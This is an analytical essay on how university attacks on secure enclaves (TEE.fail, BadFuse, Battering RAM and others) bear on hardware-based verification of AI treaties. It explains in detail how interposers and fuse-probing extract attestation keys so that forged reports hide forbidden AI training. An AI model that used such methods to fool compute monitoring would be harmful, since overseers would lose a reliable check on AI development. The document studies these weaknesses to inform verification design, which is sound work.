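# What published attacks on secure enclaves imply about the hardware attack capability of states

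## Secure enclaves, treaty verification and the claim about states

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected area of a processor. It hides a computation from the machine's owner and operating system, and it can let a remote party verify which software is running. Cloud companies sell enclaves to customers who want to rent a computer without having to trust its owner. Intel makes SGX, which protects a single application, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia builds a related feature into its AI chips.

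AI governance researchers have also proposed using secure enclaves to verify treaties. Two states that agree to limit AI development need a way to check on each other, and chips that report what software they are running would let them do so without handing over their models. But university teams keep breaking enclaves, sometimes with equipment that costs less than a good laptop. Many people infer that a state can do at least as much and probably has unpublished attacks. How far that inference holds depends on what security enclaves are designed to provide and what a published attack proves.

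### How an enclave works

On an ordinary cloud server, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, called guests) can read everything in the guests' memory, and an enclave prevents this. The white paper that introduced SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020) describes a table that records who owns each 4-kilobyte page of memory. The processor checks the table whenever software tries to write to a page, and blocks the write unless it comes from the page's owner. The hypervisor still decides when a guest runs and can switch it off, but it should not be able to alter the guest's data unnoticed.

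That protects against other software, but the memory sits in separate modules, and anyone who opens the case can reach the wires that connect them to the processor. The processor therefore encrypts data on the way out and decrypts it on the way back. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's design treats everything inside the processor package as trusted, and the memory modules and wiring as hostile. A small security processor on the same chip generates a separate key for each virtual machine and never releases it to the hypervisor.

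In current server chips, the same data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted bytes. Intel (2026) concedes in a technical paper on memory protection that someone who can repeatedly observe the encrypted memory can build a dictionary matching encrypted blocks to their contents. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the physical attacks of 2025 largely to this property. Intel's older consumer version of SGX varied the encryption at every write and resisted such attacks, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

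An enclave also has to establish what software it is running. As the software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, called the measurement, which is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes. The measurement identifies the program but does not show whether it contains a hidden back door, so somebody has to read the source code first.

Attestation is a signed statement from the chip about the software it is running. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a procedure in which a prover runs a public program inside the enclave. The chip uses its attestation key to sign a document containing the program's measurement and a hash of the input and output. The verifier checks that the signature traces back through certificates to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the published program, and that the hash matches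 the input and output. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) adds that the verifier should supply a fresh random number for the chip to include, which stops the prover from reusing an old attestation.

The verifier never handles the chip. It has only a signature and the manufacturer's assurance that the signing key belongs to a genuine enclave.

### A data centre under treaty

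In a treaty, the prover must show compliance and the verifier checks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the prover's own AI chips could sign certificates of their work, for example that a particular model came from particular code and data. The paper lists these on-chip checks as one of six possible layers of verification, alongside network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and espionage.

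Suppose a treaty lets a state run one approved model in a data centre of 10,000 AI chips and forbids it to train new models there. Both sides read the code of the serving software and compute its measurement. From then on, the verifier sends random numbers to servers at times it chooses, and each server returns a signed report. The report contains the measurement of the software and a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. *Attestable Audits* (2025) uses the same pair of hashes for confidential safety tests. If both match, the verifier learns that a genuine chip loaded the approved program and model, without seeing the weights.

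If the operators have extracted the attestation key from one of those chips, they can write a report on any computer, fill in the approved measurement, the approved hash and the verifier's random number, and sign it. The server described in the report can meanwhile be training a forbidden model. The verifier could not detect this from the report, because the key is genuine and so the signature is valid. *$\pi$Creds* (2026) says that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

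A careful verifier could limit the damage. Each chip has its own identity, so a verifier that keeps a register of chips would accept one stolen key for one machine only, and the prover would have to repeat the extraction across the building. It might not need to repeat it very often. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre would reach 10^24 operations in about 100 days, which is the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. (Gloria Z's own worry was simpler than forgery. A report on one virtual machine does not rule out a second, undeclared one beside it.)

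### What Intel and AMD leave out

Neither Intel nor AMD promises that an enclave will withstand an attacker who attaches equipment to the memory of a running machine. AMD's 2020 white paper put such attacks out of scope because they were "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". TEE.fail, an attack published in 2025, extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines using an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and memory. The interposer cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025).

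Neither vendor changed its position. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day, left the company's earlier out-of-scope statement unchanged. Intel has since published a table of what its memory protection covers. Against physical attackers, the table lists partial confidentiality and no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory.

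Companies sometimes fix physical attacks even though their threat models exclude them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD issued fixes for it in December 2025. AMD announced no fixes for another physical attack, described in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Part of the reason may be that a vendor can update firmware, whereas the memory encryption engine is built into the silicon. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is not realistic as of 2026.

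For cloud computing, the exclusion is fairly reasonable. Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company usually both runs the hypervisor and houses the machine, and that SEV-SNP treats it as untrusted in the first role but trusted in the second. That trust rests on guards, locked cages and the company's reputation, and the attestation adds nothing to it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, written by an engineer at a blockchain company, notes that anyone can run Google's published firmware on a machine in a basement and obtain a report that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

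Under a treaty, the party being verified has the strongest reason to cheat. It also owns the machines, employs the guards, and can open the hardware whenever no inspector is present. Gloria Z therefore counts every physical attack as in scope for treaty verification, and calls key extraction through the memory wiring "relatively low-hanging fruit" in that setting. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, identifies the same problem from the engineering side. Attestation good enough for cloud customers is on sale today, but attestation that resists states with physical access still requires research and development. Ansari calls the gap between the two substantial but narrowing.

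Attestation reports can also be forged without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older generation of AMD server chips. Tom's Hardware reported on another software attack, Fabricked, that lets a malicious host forge AMD's reports, even though these enclaves are designed to protect against malicious hosts.

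### What a published attack proves

If a team publishes an attack on an enclave at time *T*, and the attack cost *C*, then the cheapest possible attack on that enclave costs at most *C*, and someone had the capability to attack it by *T* at the latest. The true minimum cost may be far lower and the true date far earlier, but the publication doesn't reveal either. It therefore gives treaty designers a lower bound on the capability they must assume an opponent has.

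The argument is sound but narrow, and its terms need care. In news reports, *C* is nearly always the cost of parts and instruments, excluding salaries, training and failed attempts. The money would hardly matter to a state, but the shortage of people who can do the work might, and the reported cost doesn't measure that shortage.

The bound also applies only to the target attacked and the result achieved. An attack that reads memory does not establish that anyone can extract keys, and strictly speaking, an attack on one generation of chips proves nothing about the next. In practice, an attack can soon be extended to newer chips. According to Intel's notice, the first interposer attacks of 2025 applied only to its third-generation server chips with an older type of memory, and the extension to newer ones came out within a month.

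As for *T*, researchers normally warn the manufacturer before they publish, so even the academics had the capability before the paper's publication date.

The lack of a published attack on an enclave doesn't put a limit on what states can do, and AMD's 2020 remark about complexity shows that a judgement of difficulty can become outdated. The lack of an attack would be stronger evidence if many capable people had publicly tried and failed. AI chips seem to have had little testing of this kind. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely engage leading research labs to stress-test their products, and the same report found that companies with bug bounties rarely offer more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws.

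Finally, the bound concerns what attackers can do in a laboratory, where they own the machine and nobody is watching. A covert adversary, meaning a party that cheats only if it expects not to be caught, may have an attack and choose not to use it.

### Three claims about states

People who say that "states can break enclaves" may mean any of three things:

1. Repetition: a state can carry out any attack that someone has published.
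2. Improvement: with more money, people and access, a state can do better than the published attacks.
3. Possession: states already hold unpublished attacks on enclaves now in use.

Each claim needs more evidence than the one above it. Someone can believe that a state could improve on the universities' work without believing that it has already done so for these chips.

The claims about repetition, improvement and possession also matter for different decisions. If published attacks defeat the enclaves on sale today, a state's ability to repeat them is enough to rule those enclaves out as the sole basis of a treaty, without speculation about secret programmes. Whether states can improve on published attacks, or already possess unpublished ones, matters for the next design, which engineers will harden against everything in the literature. That design needs a safety margin that covers attacks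 its designers have never seen.

Evidence on whether a state could repeat a published attack comes from the experiments themselves: what the parts cost, how long the attack took, what access it needed and whether other teams have reproduced it. A treaty party already has prolonged local access to the machine, which AMD considered hard to get. The remaining doubt is about practical skill, because papers leave out much of what makes an attack work in the lab, and a demonstration on one server is some way from a routine that technicians can apply to hundreds.

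A state seeking better attacks than the published ones would care little about a lower price. It would want attacks that leave no trace, work at scale, or succeed against chips that defeat the low-cost methods. One source of evidence is open laboratories with expensive instruments, since comparing their results with those of a $1,000 kit gives some idea of what more money buys. Another is leaked and declassified records of what states have built when they funded hardware attacks. Both are relevant to the strongest attacker that planners consider, a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power, which RAND labels OC5. Against the claim that states have better attacks, one can argue that talent is the scarce input, that much of it works at universities, and that a secret programme forgoes the criticism that open research receives.

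Political access further complicates the comparison. Gloria Z observes that whoever can certify an attestation key can in principle produce valid reports without possessing the chip. A government with legal power over Intel, AMD or Nvidia might therefore be able to order the company to certify a key, while others would have to attack the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that Intel and AMD keep the root keys needed for this, but calls the suggestion speculative. If it is right, the United States has the advantage, because all three companies have their headquarters there, and a treaty partner without such companies would still have to open machines.

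Only a leaked document or a captured tool aimed at a current enclave could directly support the claim that a state now possesses an attack on one. All other evidence is inference from similar cases. Past discoveries of state tools give some idea of the secret lead, the time between a state's private discovery and the same discovery in public. Studies of zero-days, vulnerabilities unknown to a product's maker, give estimates of how long they stay secret and of the rediscovery rate, the share that outsiders find independently in a given period. Most of these cases involve ordinary software, so applying them to enclaves means assuming that hardware vulnerabilities follow similar patterns.

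*$\pi$Creds* notes that many companies now run AI models for their customers inside enclaves. This gives intelligence agencies a reason to look for ways to break into them, even if no treaty is ever signed. But an agency that can compel the cloud company to hand over data has less need to break the chip, and may have spent its effort elsewhere.

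## Academic experiments: what small budgets have achieved

Between 2019 and 2025, university teams published five attacks that defeat enclaves through the computer's memory: Membuster, BadRAM, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. BadFuse followed in May 2026 and needs no special hardware. These six attacks are the main evidence that enclaves are cheap to break. The prices quoted for the memory attacks range from $10 to $170,000, but the attacks achieved quite different results.

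### Five attacks through the memory

A processor can encrypt the data it sends to memory, but it has to send the address unencrypted because ordinary memory modules can't decrypt it. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, exploited this with an attack called Membuster. They fitted an interposer under a memory module in a machine with a consumer Intel chip and recorded which addresses an SGX enclave used. One target was a spell-checker, which looks up each word at a particular place in its dictionary, so the addresses revealed the words of a confidential document without any decryption. A single run of the program leaked most of the sensitive data.

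BadRAM gives the processor false information about its memory. Every memory module carries a small chip that reports the module's size when the computer starts. In *BadRAM*, De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues (2025) altered that chip so that the module reported twice its real size. The processor then had two addresses for the same physical location, and its ownership checks protected only one of them. Through the other, an attacker could corrupt the encrypted memory of a guest protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, or restore its old contents. SecurityWeek put the cost of the equipment at $10. If the manufacturer had left the chip unlocked, an attacker with administrator rights could carry out the whole attack in software, according to the researchers quoted in Security Boulevard's *AMD Chip VM Memory Protections Broken by BadRAM* (2024).

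Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM, which became public in December 2024, with software fixes that included checks at start-up for duplicate addresses. By February 2025, the group behind BadRAM had told both companies about Battering RAM, which gets around those fixes. Its interposer behaves normally while the computer starts and creates the duplicate addresses later, when the attacker flips a switch. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that led the work, says the device cost less than 50 euros. According to SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device*, it gave the team access to any SGX-protected memory in readable form and broke SEV-SNP's attestation. It works only with DDR4, the older of the two types of memory in current servers.

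WireTap and TEE.fail come from a group at Georgia Tech and Purdue. Their interposers are passive, like Membuster's, but record the encrypted data as well as the addresses. WireTap extracted an attestation key from an Intel server with DDR4 memory, using second-hand electronics that cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. TEE.fail did the equivalent on newer DDR5 memory about a month later.

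| Attack | Team and year | Target | Equipment cost | Access needed | Time on the machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster | UC Berkeley, SK Hynix, Texas A&M, 2020 | Intel SGX on a consumer chip (DDR4) | $170,000 to buy one analyser; $6,500 to $8,000 a month to rent others | Interposer fitted before start-up; control of the operating system | One run of the target program | Document text and database queries inferred from addresses; no keys |
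| BadRAM | KU Leuven, Lübeck, Birmingham, 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | The memory module's configuration chip; software alone if it is unlocked | One change to the module before start-up | Guest memory corrupted or replayed |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven, Birmingham, Durham, 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP (DDR4) | $50 | Interposer under a memory module | Brief access to fit the interposer, which stays in place | SGX memory read; SEV-SNP attestation broken |
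| WireTap | Georgia Tech, Purdue, 2025 | Intel SGX on servers (DDR4) | Under $1,000 | Interposer; control of the operating system | Under 45 minutes | Attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue, van Schaik LLC, 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP (DDR5) | Under $1,000 | Interposer; control of the operating system | About 15 minutes | On Intel, a key that certifies attestation keys; on AMD, a guest's own signing keys |

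Accounts differ on how long the TEE.fail attack takes. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, calls it a "three-minute attack", while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives 15 minutes, citing the researchers' paper. Neither figure includes the time attackers need to build the interposer and work out how the target machine arranges its memory.

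The cost column also should not be read as a trend. The cheapest attack came second and the two that cost nearly $1,000 came last, but a $10 attack on AMD's memory checks achieves something different from a $1,000 attack on Intel's keys.

### How equal ciphertexts reveal a key

TEE.fail works because current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. If a program keeps writing either "yes" or "no" to one location, the attacker sees only two ciphertexts. Once they know what one means, they can read every later answer.

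This leak would be minor for most data, because a block is 128 bits long and random blocks of that length practically never repeat. It becomes serious when a program writes values from a short list that the attacker can work out in advance, as the code that produces digital signatures does.

Intel's attestation uses a standard signature scheme called ECDSA. For each signature, the signer picks a fresh secret number $k$ and multiplies a fixed, public point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, the software splits $k$ into pieces of a few bits each and prepares a table with the result for every possible piece. It then goes through $k$ and copies the table entry for each piece into a working location. With four-bit pieces, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit $k$ takes 64 copies.

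Every copy passes through memory, where the interposer records its ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, who built TEE.fail and summarise it in a poster of the same name, compiled a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table entries. They matched each recorded copy against the dictionary, and each match gave them a few more bits of $k$. This can work even when the cryptographic code has no flaws. Programmers write such code to take the same time whatever the value of $k$, which defeats attackers who measure timing but not those who can recognise the values in memory.

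The rest is algebra. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, $r$ and $s$, which satisfy

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r d) \bmod n,$$

where $z$ is the hash of the signed message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the private key. Anyone who holds the message and the signature knows everything in the equation except $k$ and $d$. Once $k$ is known,

$$d = r^{-1}(s k - z) \bmod n.$$

One signature is therefore enough, and the team did extract Intel's key from a single signing operation.

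Getting a clean recording was hard. Intel requires at least eight memory modules before it will enable SGX or TDX, which with DDR5 means 16 channels, and the team's equipment could record only one. They worked out which addresses went to which module, then changed the operating system to put the data they wanted on the channel they were recording. They also had to keep the processor from holding that data in its internal cache, where an interposer can't read it, and to control the enclave's execution closely enough to start recording at the right moment. These steps require full control of the operating system, which the owner of a machine already has.

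### What the stolen key can vouch for

Intel certifies one long-term key for each machine, the provisioning certification key. A small enclave written by Intel holds this key and uses it to certify the attestation key, which signs reports. TEE.fail extracted the long-term key, so the researchers could create their own attestation keys and certify them.

A verifier who receives a report signed this way finds an unbroken chain of certificates back to Intel, even if the report comes from a computer with another company's processor. The researchers forged a TDX report containing nonsensical measurements, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SGX and TDX rely on the same certifying enclave, so one extraction compromises both.

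The team's attack on Nvidia's system exploited the lack of a link between two reports. In a confidential AI service, the processor and the GPU each attest to their own state, and the customer assumes that they are in the same computer. According to Goodin, Nvidia's reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so someone who can forge the processor's report can present it alongside a genuine report from a GPU somewhere else. The team didn't extract a key from an Nvidia chip or read a GPU's memory, so the result is weaker than some headlines suggested.

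Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a tool for running applications inside TDX. They got two applications, a programming notebook and a chat interface for a language model, to pass Nvidia's attestation while running with no enclave protection, though they didn't own a GPU. Under a treaty, a prover might use the same trick to present reports from GPUs doing permitted work while other GPUs did something else. Nvidia told Goodin that physical controls, together with "trust controls such as those provided by Intel TDX", reduce the risk, but the attack had just broken TDX. Nvidia could presumably tie its reports more closely to the machine that uses the GPU, but Intel has no comparable remedy for chips it has already sold.

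On AMD's newest server chips, TEE.fail got past a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. AMD had added the feature to stop software attacks of this kind, but it doesn't stop an attacker from reading the encrypted data off the memory wires. TEE.fail extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside the guest, not the key AMD's processor uses to sign attestations. It therefore proves that an attacker with $1,000 can steal secrets from a current AMD enclave, but doesn't by itself prove that they can forge AMD's attestation reports.

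Secret Network, a blockchain service, keeps a master key inside SGX enclaves. The researchers could have joined the network with a forged attestation report, but instead they read a node's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. This attack would have worked even if Intel had perfectly protected the enclaves it uses to sign attestation reports.

### From $170,000 to under $1,000

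Chuang and colleagues write that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and that this was "vastly overestimated". That figure comes from the Membuster paper, where it is the purchase price of one analyser. The same paper lists two others that anyone could rent, for $6,500 and $8,000 a month. Measured against the cheapest option in 2019, a month's rental, the cost fell about sevenfold, not the 170-fold that the purchase price implies. The drop is still large, and it happened because the attackers found ways to manage with worse equipment, not simply because electronics became cheaper.

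Membuster recorded memory addresses continuously while a program ran. On typical memory, these came to about 4.5 gigabytes a second, which filled an analyser's 64 gigabytes of storage in 14 seconds. Recording the data too would have needed about four times the capacity. TEE.fail controlled the enclave so closely that it needed only a short recording from one channel, so it could use outdated logic analysers that were not designed for this purpose.

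Slowing the memory down also helped, because an analyser has to sample at least as fast as the memory runs. Whoever controls the machine can often set that speed, as Lee and colleagues pointed out in 2019, and the WireTap team lowered it. Keysight (2025), which makes such test equipment, stresses that neither WireTap nor Battering RAM needed an exotic laboratory.

Meanwhile, SGX's memory encryption got weaker. Membuster attacked the older consumer version, whose stronger encryption meant the attack could observe only memory addresses. That version gave programs less than 100 megabytes of protected memory on the chips of the time. Server enclaves have to protect up to a terabyte, and Intel weakened the encryption to make that possible. In 2019 an attacker with a $170,000 analyser could infer which words were in a document, and six years later second-hand parts were enough to forge Intel's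 attestations.

A state could buy a fast modern analyser and skip some of the tricks that old ones require, so some proposed defences would stop only poorly funded attackers. WireTap suggests, among other things, forcing memory to run at higher speeds, which would make old analysers useless. But in 2019 Lee and colleagues found commercial analysers that could already keep up with the fastest standard DDR4 memory. Treaty designers should not rely on a defence that works by raising the price of the equipment.

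### BadFuse and the limits of updates

BadFuse doesn't involve hardware, whereas all the memory attacks do, except BadRAM on unlocked modules. Muyan Shen and Yu Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences describe BadFuse in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. Their target was "Milan", the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first to support SEV-SNP.

AMD designed SEV-SNP to recover from security holes. Each chip has a secret root seed, from which it derives a different signing key for every firmware version using a chain of hashes. The root seed is $S_{255}$, and each step down is $S_{i-1} = H(S_i)$, where $H$ is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Firmware version $v$ receives a secret derived from $S_v$, from which it can calculate the secrets of older versions but not of newer ones. When AMD fixes a hole, it raises the version number, and customers stop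 accepting reports signed under the old one. An attacker who has broken the old firmware cannot derive the new keys from it.

Shen and Qin started with such a flaw. AMD had listed it in a 2021 security bulletin with almost no technical detail, and they worked out how to use it to run their own code on the chip's security processor. The flaw can't be removed, because it is in code built permanently into the silicon and the chip still accepts old firmware. AMD responded in 2021 by raising the version number, which was a sound remedy as long as the root seed stayed secret.

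The chip stores the seed in fuses, tiny elements that can change from 0 to 1 but not back. AMD blocks software from reading these fuses after the chip has started, but Shen and Qin found that it doesn't block writing to them. They could set one fuse to 1, restart the machine and see whether its signing key had changed. If it had, the bit was originally 0; otherwise it was already 1. Repeating this for all 256 bits gives the whole seed. By the end, every bit of the chip's own seed is 1, but the attacker has a copy of the original, which is the one AMD's certificates cover. Shen and Qin also found a way to make the chip trust firmware that they have signed themselves and labelled with the highest possible version number.

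Someone who has $S_{255}$, the top of the chain, can calculate the key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet, so an update can't give the chip a key the attacker doesn't know. If a customer insists on the latest firmware, the attacker can supply a report showing that version, with a valid signature. The customer can't tell from a report whether a particular chip's seed has been extracted. The safe course is to stop relying on attestation from this generation of chips, at least from any that have been in untrusted hands.

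AMD saw no need to act. In a reply that Shen and Qin reproduce, it said that BadFuse first requires the older vulnerability, which AMD had already disclosed. That is true, but AMD had responded to that vulnerability with the hash chain, which BadFuse defeats.

Shen and Qin demonstrated the fuse attack only on Milan, and AMD's later generations have an additional check that fixes the vulnerability they used to get in. Still, they used an ordinary server processor and motherboard. Earlier researchers had to open the machine and disturb the chip's power supply to get the same seed, whereas Shen and Qin replaced the firmware through the board's remote management controller.

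### What the equipment cost leaves out

The TEE.fail poster has six authors. As an illustration, if four of them each spent half a year on the project, at $150,000 a year including overheads, their time would have cost $300,000, or 300 times as much as the parts.

The attacks also required people with relevant experience. Battering RAM came from the team that had already made BadRAM, and TEE.fail came from the team that had already made WireTap. Each group began its later project with working equipment, knowledge of the target and experience of what goes wrong. The phrase "computer hobbyists" in the TEE.fail poster fairly describes the people who could solder the interposer, but less plausibly those who could have invented the attack.

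Published papers mention some failures, usually the ones that lead up to the solution, but a project that failed altogether would probably never have become a paper. Lee and colleagues needed the processor to fetch data from memory rather than from its cache. They couldn't simply turn the cache off, because the usual controls for this don't apply to SGX memory. Flooding the cache with other data was too slow, since clearing all of it took about 100 milliseconds and the spell-checker moved on to a new word roughly every microsecond. They eventually devised a way to squeeze the enclave's data into a small part of the cache. They also note that an attacker has to work out the layout of memory addresses afresh for each processor model.

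Once an attack is public, the cost of repeating it is much closer to the cost of the equipment. The Battering RAM team released everything needed to build its interposer, and Shen and Qin released the source code for their whole attack. To copy published work, a state needs the parts and some competent engineers. Developing its own attack also means paying for the discovery, including failed attempts. Even if that came to several million dollars, it would be small compared with the price of a data centre with 10,000 AI chips.

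The supply of people is a more serious constraint. Three groups produced all five memory attacks. This could mean that very few people can do the work, so a government might struggle to assemble a team. Or it could mean that few people have tried, and that a government would find plenty who could do it. I don't think the number of groups can settle this, but the speed of the KU Leuven group is suggestive. It had a new attack that defeated the fixes at most about two months after BadRAM was published.

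### What researchers choose to publish

Researchers often promote these attacks as cheap. Jesse De Meulemeester, the first author of Battering RAM, told KU Leuven that a 50-euro device "overpowers Intel's and AMD's multi-million investments". One of Chuang and colleagues' research questions was whether low-budget hobbyists could carry out such attacks. Academics who set out to find the cheapest attack will report low prices, so a treaty designer can learn little from those prices about what an attacker could do with more money.

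Battering RAM's $50 interposer can't defeat the 28-bit check value that Intel's TDX can store with each piece of data, because it can't replay the check value along with the data. A more elaborate interposer that intercepts and replays everything is possible in theory, but it would cost more and take longer to build. A university team that has already made its point with the cheaper device has little reason to build one, but a state that needed to defeat TDX would have a reason to.

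Expensive work can still be published, though. Lee and colleagues presented Membuster at a leading security conference because nobody had shown such an attack before, even though their equipment options included a $170,000 analyser and their result was fairly modest. Published research probably underrepresents tedious work more than expensive work. Academics get little credit for adapting a known attack to 20 processor models, or for making it reliable enough for a technician to use.

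AMD acknowledged the vulnerability behind BadFuse in 2021, and a public exploit appeared in 2026. In between, anyone patient enough to take apart the old firmware could have found what Shen and Qin found. They remark that most entries in AMD's bulletins lack the detail needed to exploit them, so there may be a backlog of flaws that AMD has confirmed but for which nobody has published an exploit. An intelligence agency could pay people to go through that backlog, but the lack of published exploits is not evidence that one has.

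Published attacks can also make enclaves look easier to break than they are, because researchers who spend a year failing to break one rarely publish. The literature therefore contains the successes without the number of attempts. Six successes in eight attempts would suggest that a state could break almost any enclave it chose, while six in 100 would suggest that some designs are much harder to break than the published successes imply.

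### Guarded data centres

The best argument that the publicity exaggerates the danger is that these attacks require physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security. An attacker would have to get an interposer inside, install it on a live system and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it. The researchers faced none of these obstacles because they attacked machines they controlled, using copies of the real systems for the blockchain services. Many of those services, however, let anyone join with a computer at home, which is one of the worst places to rely on an enclave.

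Meta told Goodin that it had added its own safeguards to its WhatsApp system that would stop a TEE.fail attacker from impersonating its servers, but it didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD enclave.

The researchers reply that an attacker may need very little access. One version of the TEE.fail equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, and the attacker doesn't have to return after extracting the key. The Battering RAM team suggests that someone could add its interposer to memory modules in the factory or during shipping. KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace. That is true for software, but anyone who opens the case and knows what to look for could find an extra circuit board under the memory. Nobody on these teams has shown that the equipment would get past the guards of a real data centre. The guards therefore give an ordinary cloud customer worried about outsiders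 good protection against the interposer attacks, but little against BadFuse, which a dishonest administrator could carry out from a desk.

Under a treaty, the guards work for the prover, which also undermines the remedies the industry has adopted since 2025. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services now check that an enclave is in a reputable cloud data centre, or accept only processors from an approved list. Both measures rely on an operator whom everyone trusts to keep attackers away from the machines. Two rival states would have to create such an operator or send inspectors to guard the machines instead.

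## Invasive chip analysis: what better equipment adds

An interposer records only what leaves the processor, so better memory encryption could stop it from revealing keys. But the keys would still be in the silicon. In an invasive attack, the attacker opens the chip's package and reads or changes the circuit itself.

The tools come from failure analysis, which means finding out why a chip doesn't work. Chip makers need them to debug their products, so any country with a serious chip industry has people who use them every day.

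### What a failure-analysis laboratory can do

The package encloses the die, a thin piece of silicon with transistors at the bottom and several layers of metal wiring above them. Engineers can remove the package with acid or plasma, then strip the layers one at a time, photograph each under a microscope and work out the circuit from the pictures. This destroys the chip, but an attacker can do it to a spare copy and use the resulting map to attack the real target.

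If the opened chip still works, attackers can place needles thinner than a micrometre on its internal wires and record the signals as it runs. Encrypted memory doesn't prevent this, because the data has to be readable somewhere in the processor core. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes equipment prices as part of its rules for testing smartcards. Its *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) puts probing stations, optical microscopes and chemical tools at €10,000 to €200,000 each, and the best electron microscopes above that.

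A laser can make a chip malfunction at a chosen moment. A short pulse on the right transistors can make the processor skip one instruction, such as the one that rejects unsigned software. Commercial laser stations cost from $10,000 to $150,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers hope to democratize laser-based processor hacking*, and two researchers planned a $500 version.

The most versatile instrument is the focused ion beam, which fires charged atoms, usually gallium, at the die. A weak beam produces an image, and a stronger one can cut a wire to disconnect an alarm. The machine can also deposit new metal, so an engineer can reroute a signal on a finished chip. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) puts the purchase price at several hundred thousand dollars, with running costs of tens of thousands a year. But a university laboratory will rent one out for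 about $200 an hour, or two to three times that with a trained operator.

*Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (2011), a set of workshop slides, says that invasive methods have "almost unlimited capabilities to extract information from chips" but that they leave evidence of tampering or even destroy the device.

### Six months, then six hours

In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran a small security company called Flylogic, broke an Infineon security chip. Computers used chips of this family as trusted platform modules, which store a machine's keys. Tarnovsky (2010) described the general method in conference slides. Such chips often have a mesh of fine wires over the circuit to detect intruders, and the attacker gets past it by editing the chip with an ion beam. He then finds the internal wires that carry unencrypted data, puts needles on them and reads the chip's code as it passes.

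Tarnovsky used up many chips in the work, which took six months according to *Black Hat Engineer Cracks TPM Chip* (Redmond Magazine, 2010) or about nine according to *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010). Redmond Magazine put the commercial cost of such reverse-engineering at about $200,000. Once he had the method, he apparently took six more hours to extract a licence key from an Xbox 360, which contained a similar chip, according to *Hacker extracts crypto key from TPM* (2010).

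Infineon replied that it had known this type of attack was possible. In a news story reposted as *h4x0r loose definition* (2010), the company said independent tests had found that the attack required so much skill that few users were at risk. That's a fair answer for someone who has lost a laptop, but it would reassure a treaty verifier much less, since a state can hire people who have that skill. Tarnovsky was a former US military security specialist, according to LinuxSecurity's *Infineon SLE66 Chip Cracked By Expert At Black Hat Conference*.

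### The Raspberry Pi challenge

Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, released a microcontroller called the RP2350 in 2024 and offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from it. Nobody managed it in the first month, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four working attacks, according to its *Security through transparency*. Two of them disturbed the chip's power supply, one used a laser and one used an ion beam. A security company that Raspberry Pi had hired found a fifth, which used electromagnetic pulses.

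Kévin Courdesses, who carried out the laser attack, built his own equipment. He ground away part of the package to expose the back of the die and fired a laser pulse just before the chip checked the signature on its software. The chip then checked a genuine program but ran his instead. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) counts his system among several home-built systems that have brought the cost below €1,000. Raspberry Pi said afterwards that it had lowered its estimate of how costly and complex laser attacks are.

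The ion-beam attack is more relevant to enclaves because it reads keys directly from the chip's permanent memory. The RP2350 stores them in antifuses, tiny insulating gaps that conduct once a high voltage has permanently broken them down. A broken gap represents a 1 and an intact one a 0. The break is too small to see with an ordinary electron microscope. Synopsys, which designed this memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect" by physical attack, and at least one well-known security testing firm assumed as a matter of policy that antifuses were safe.

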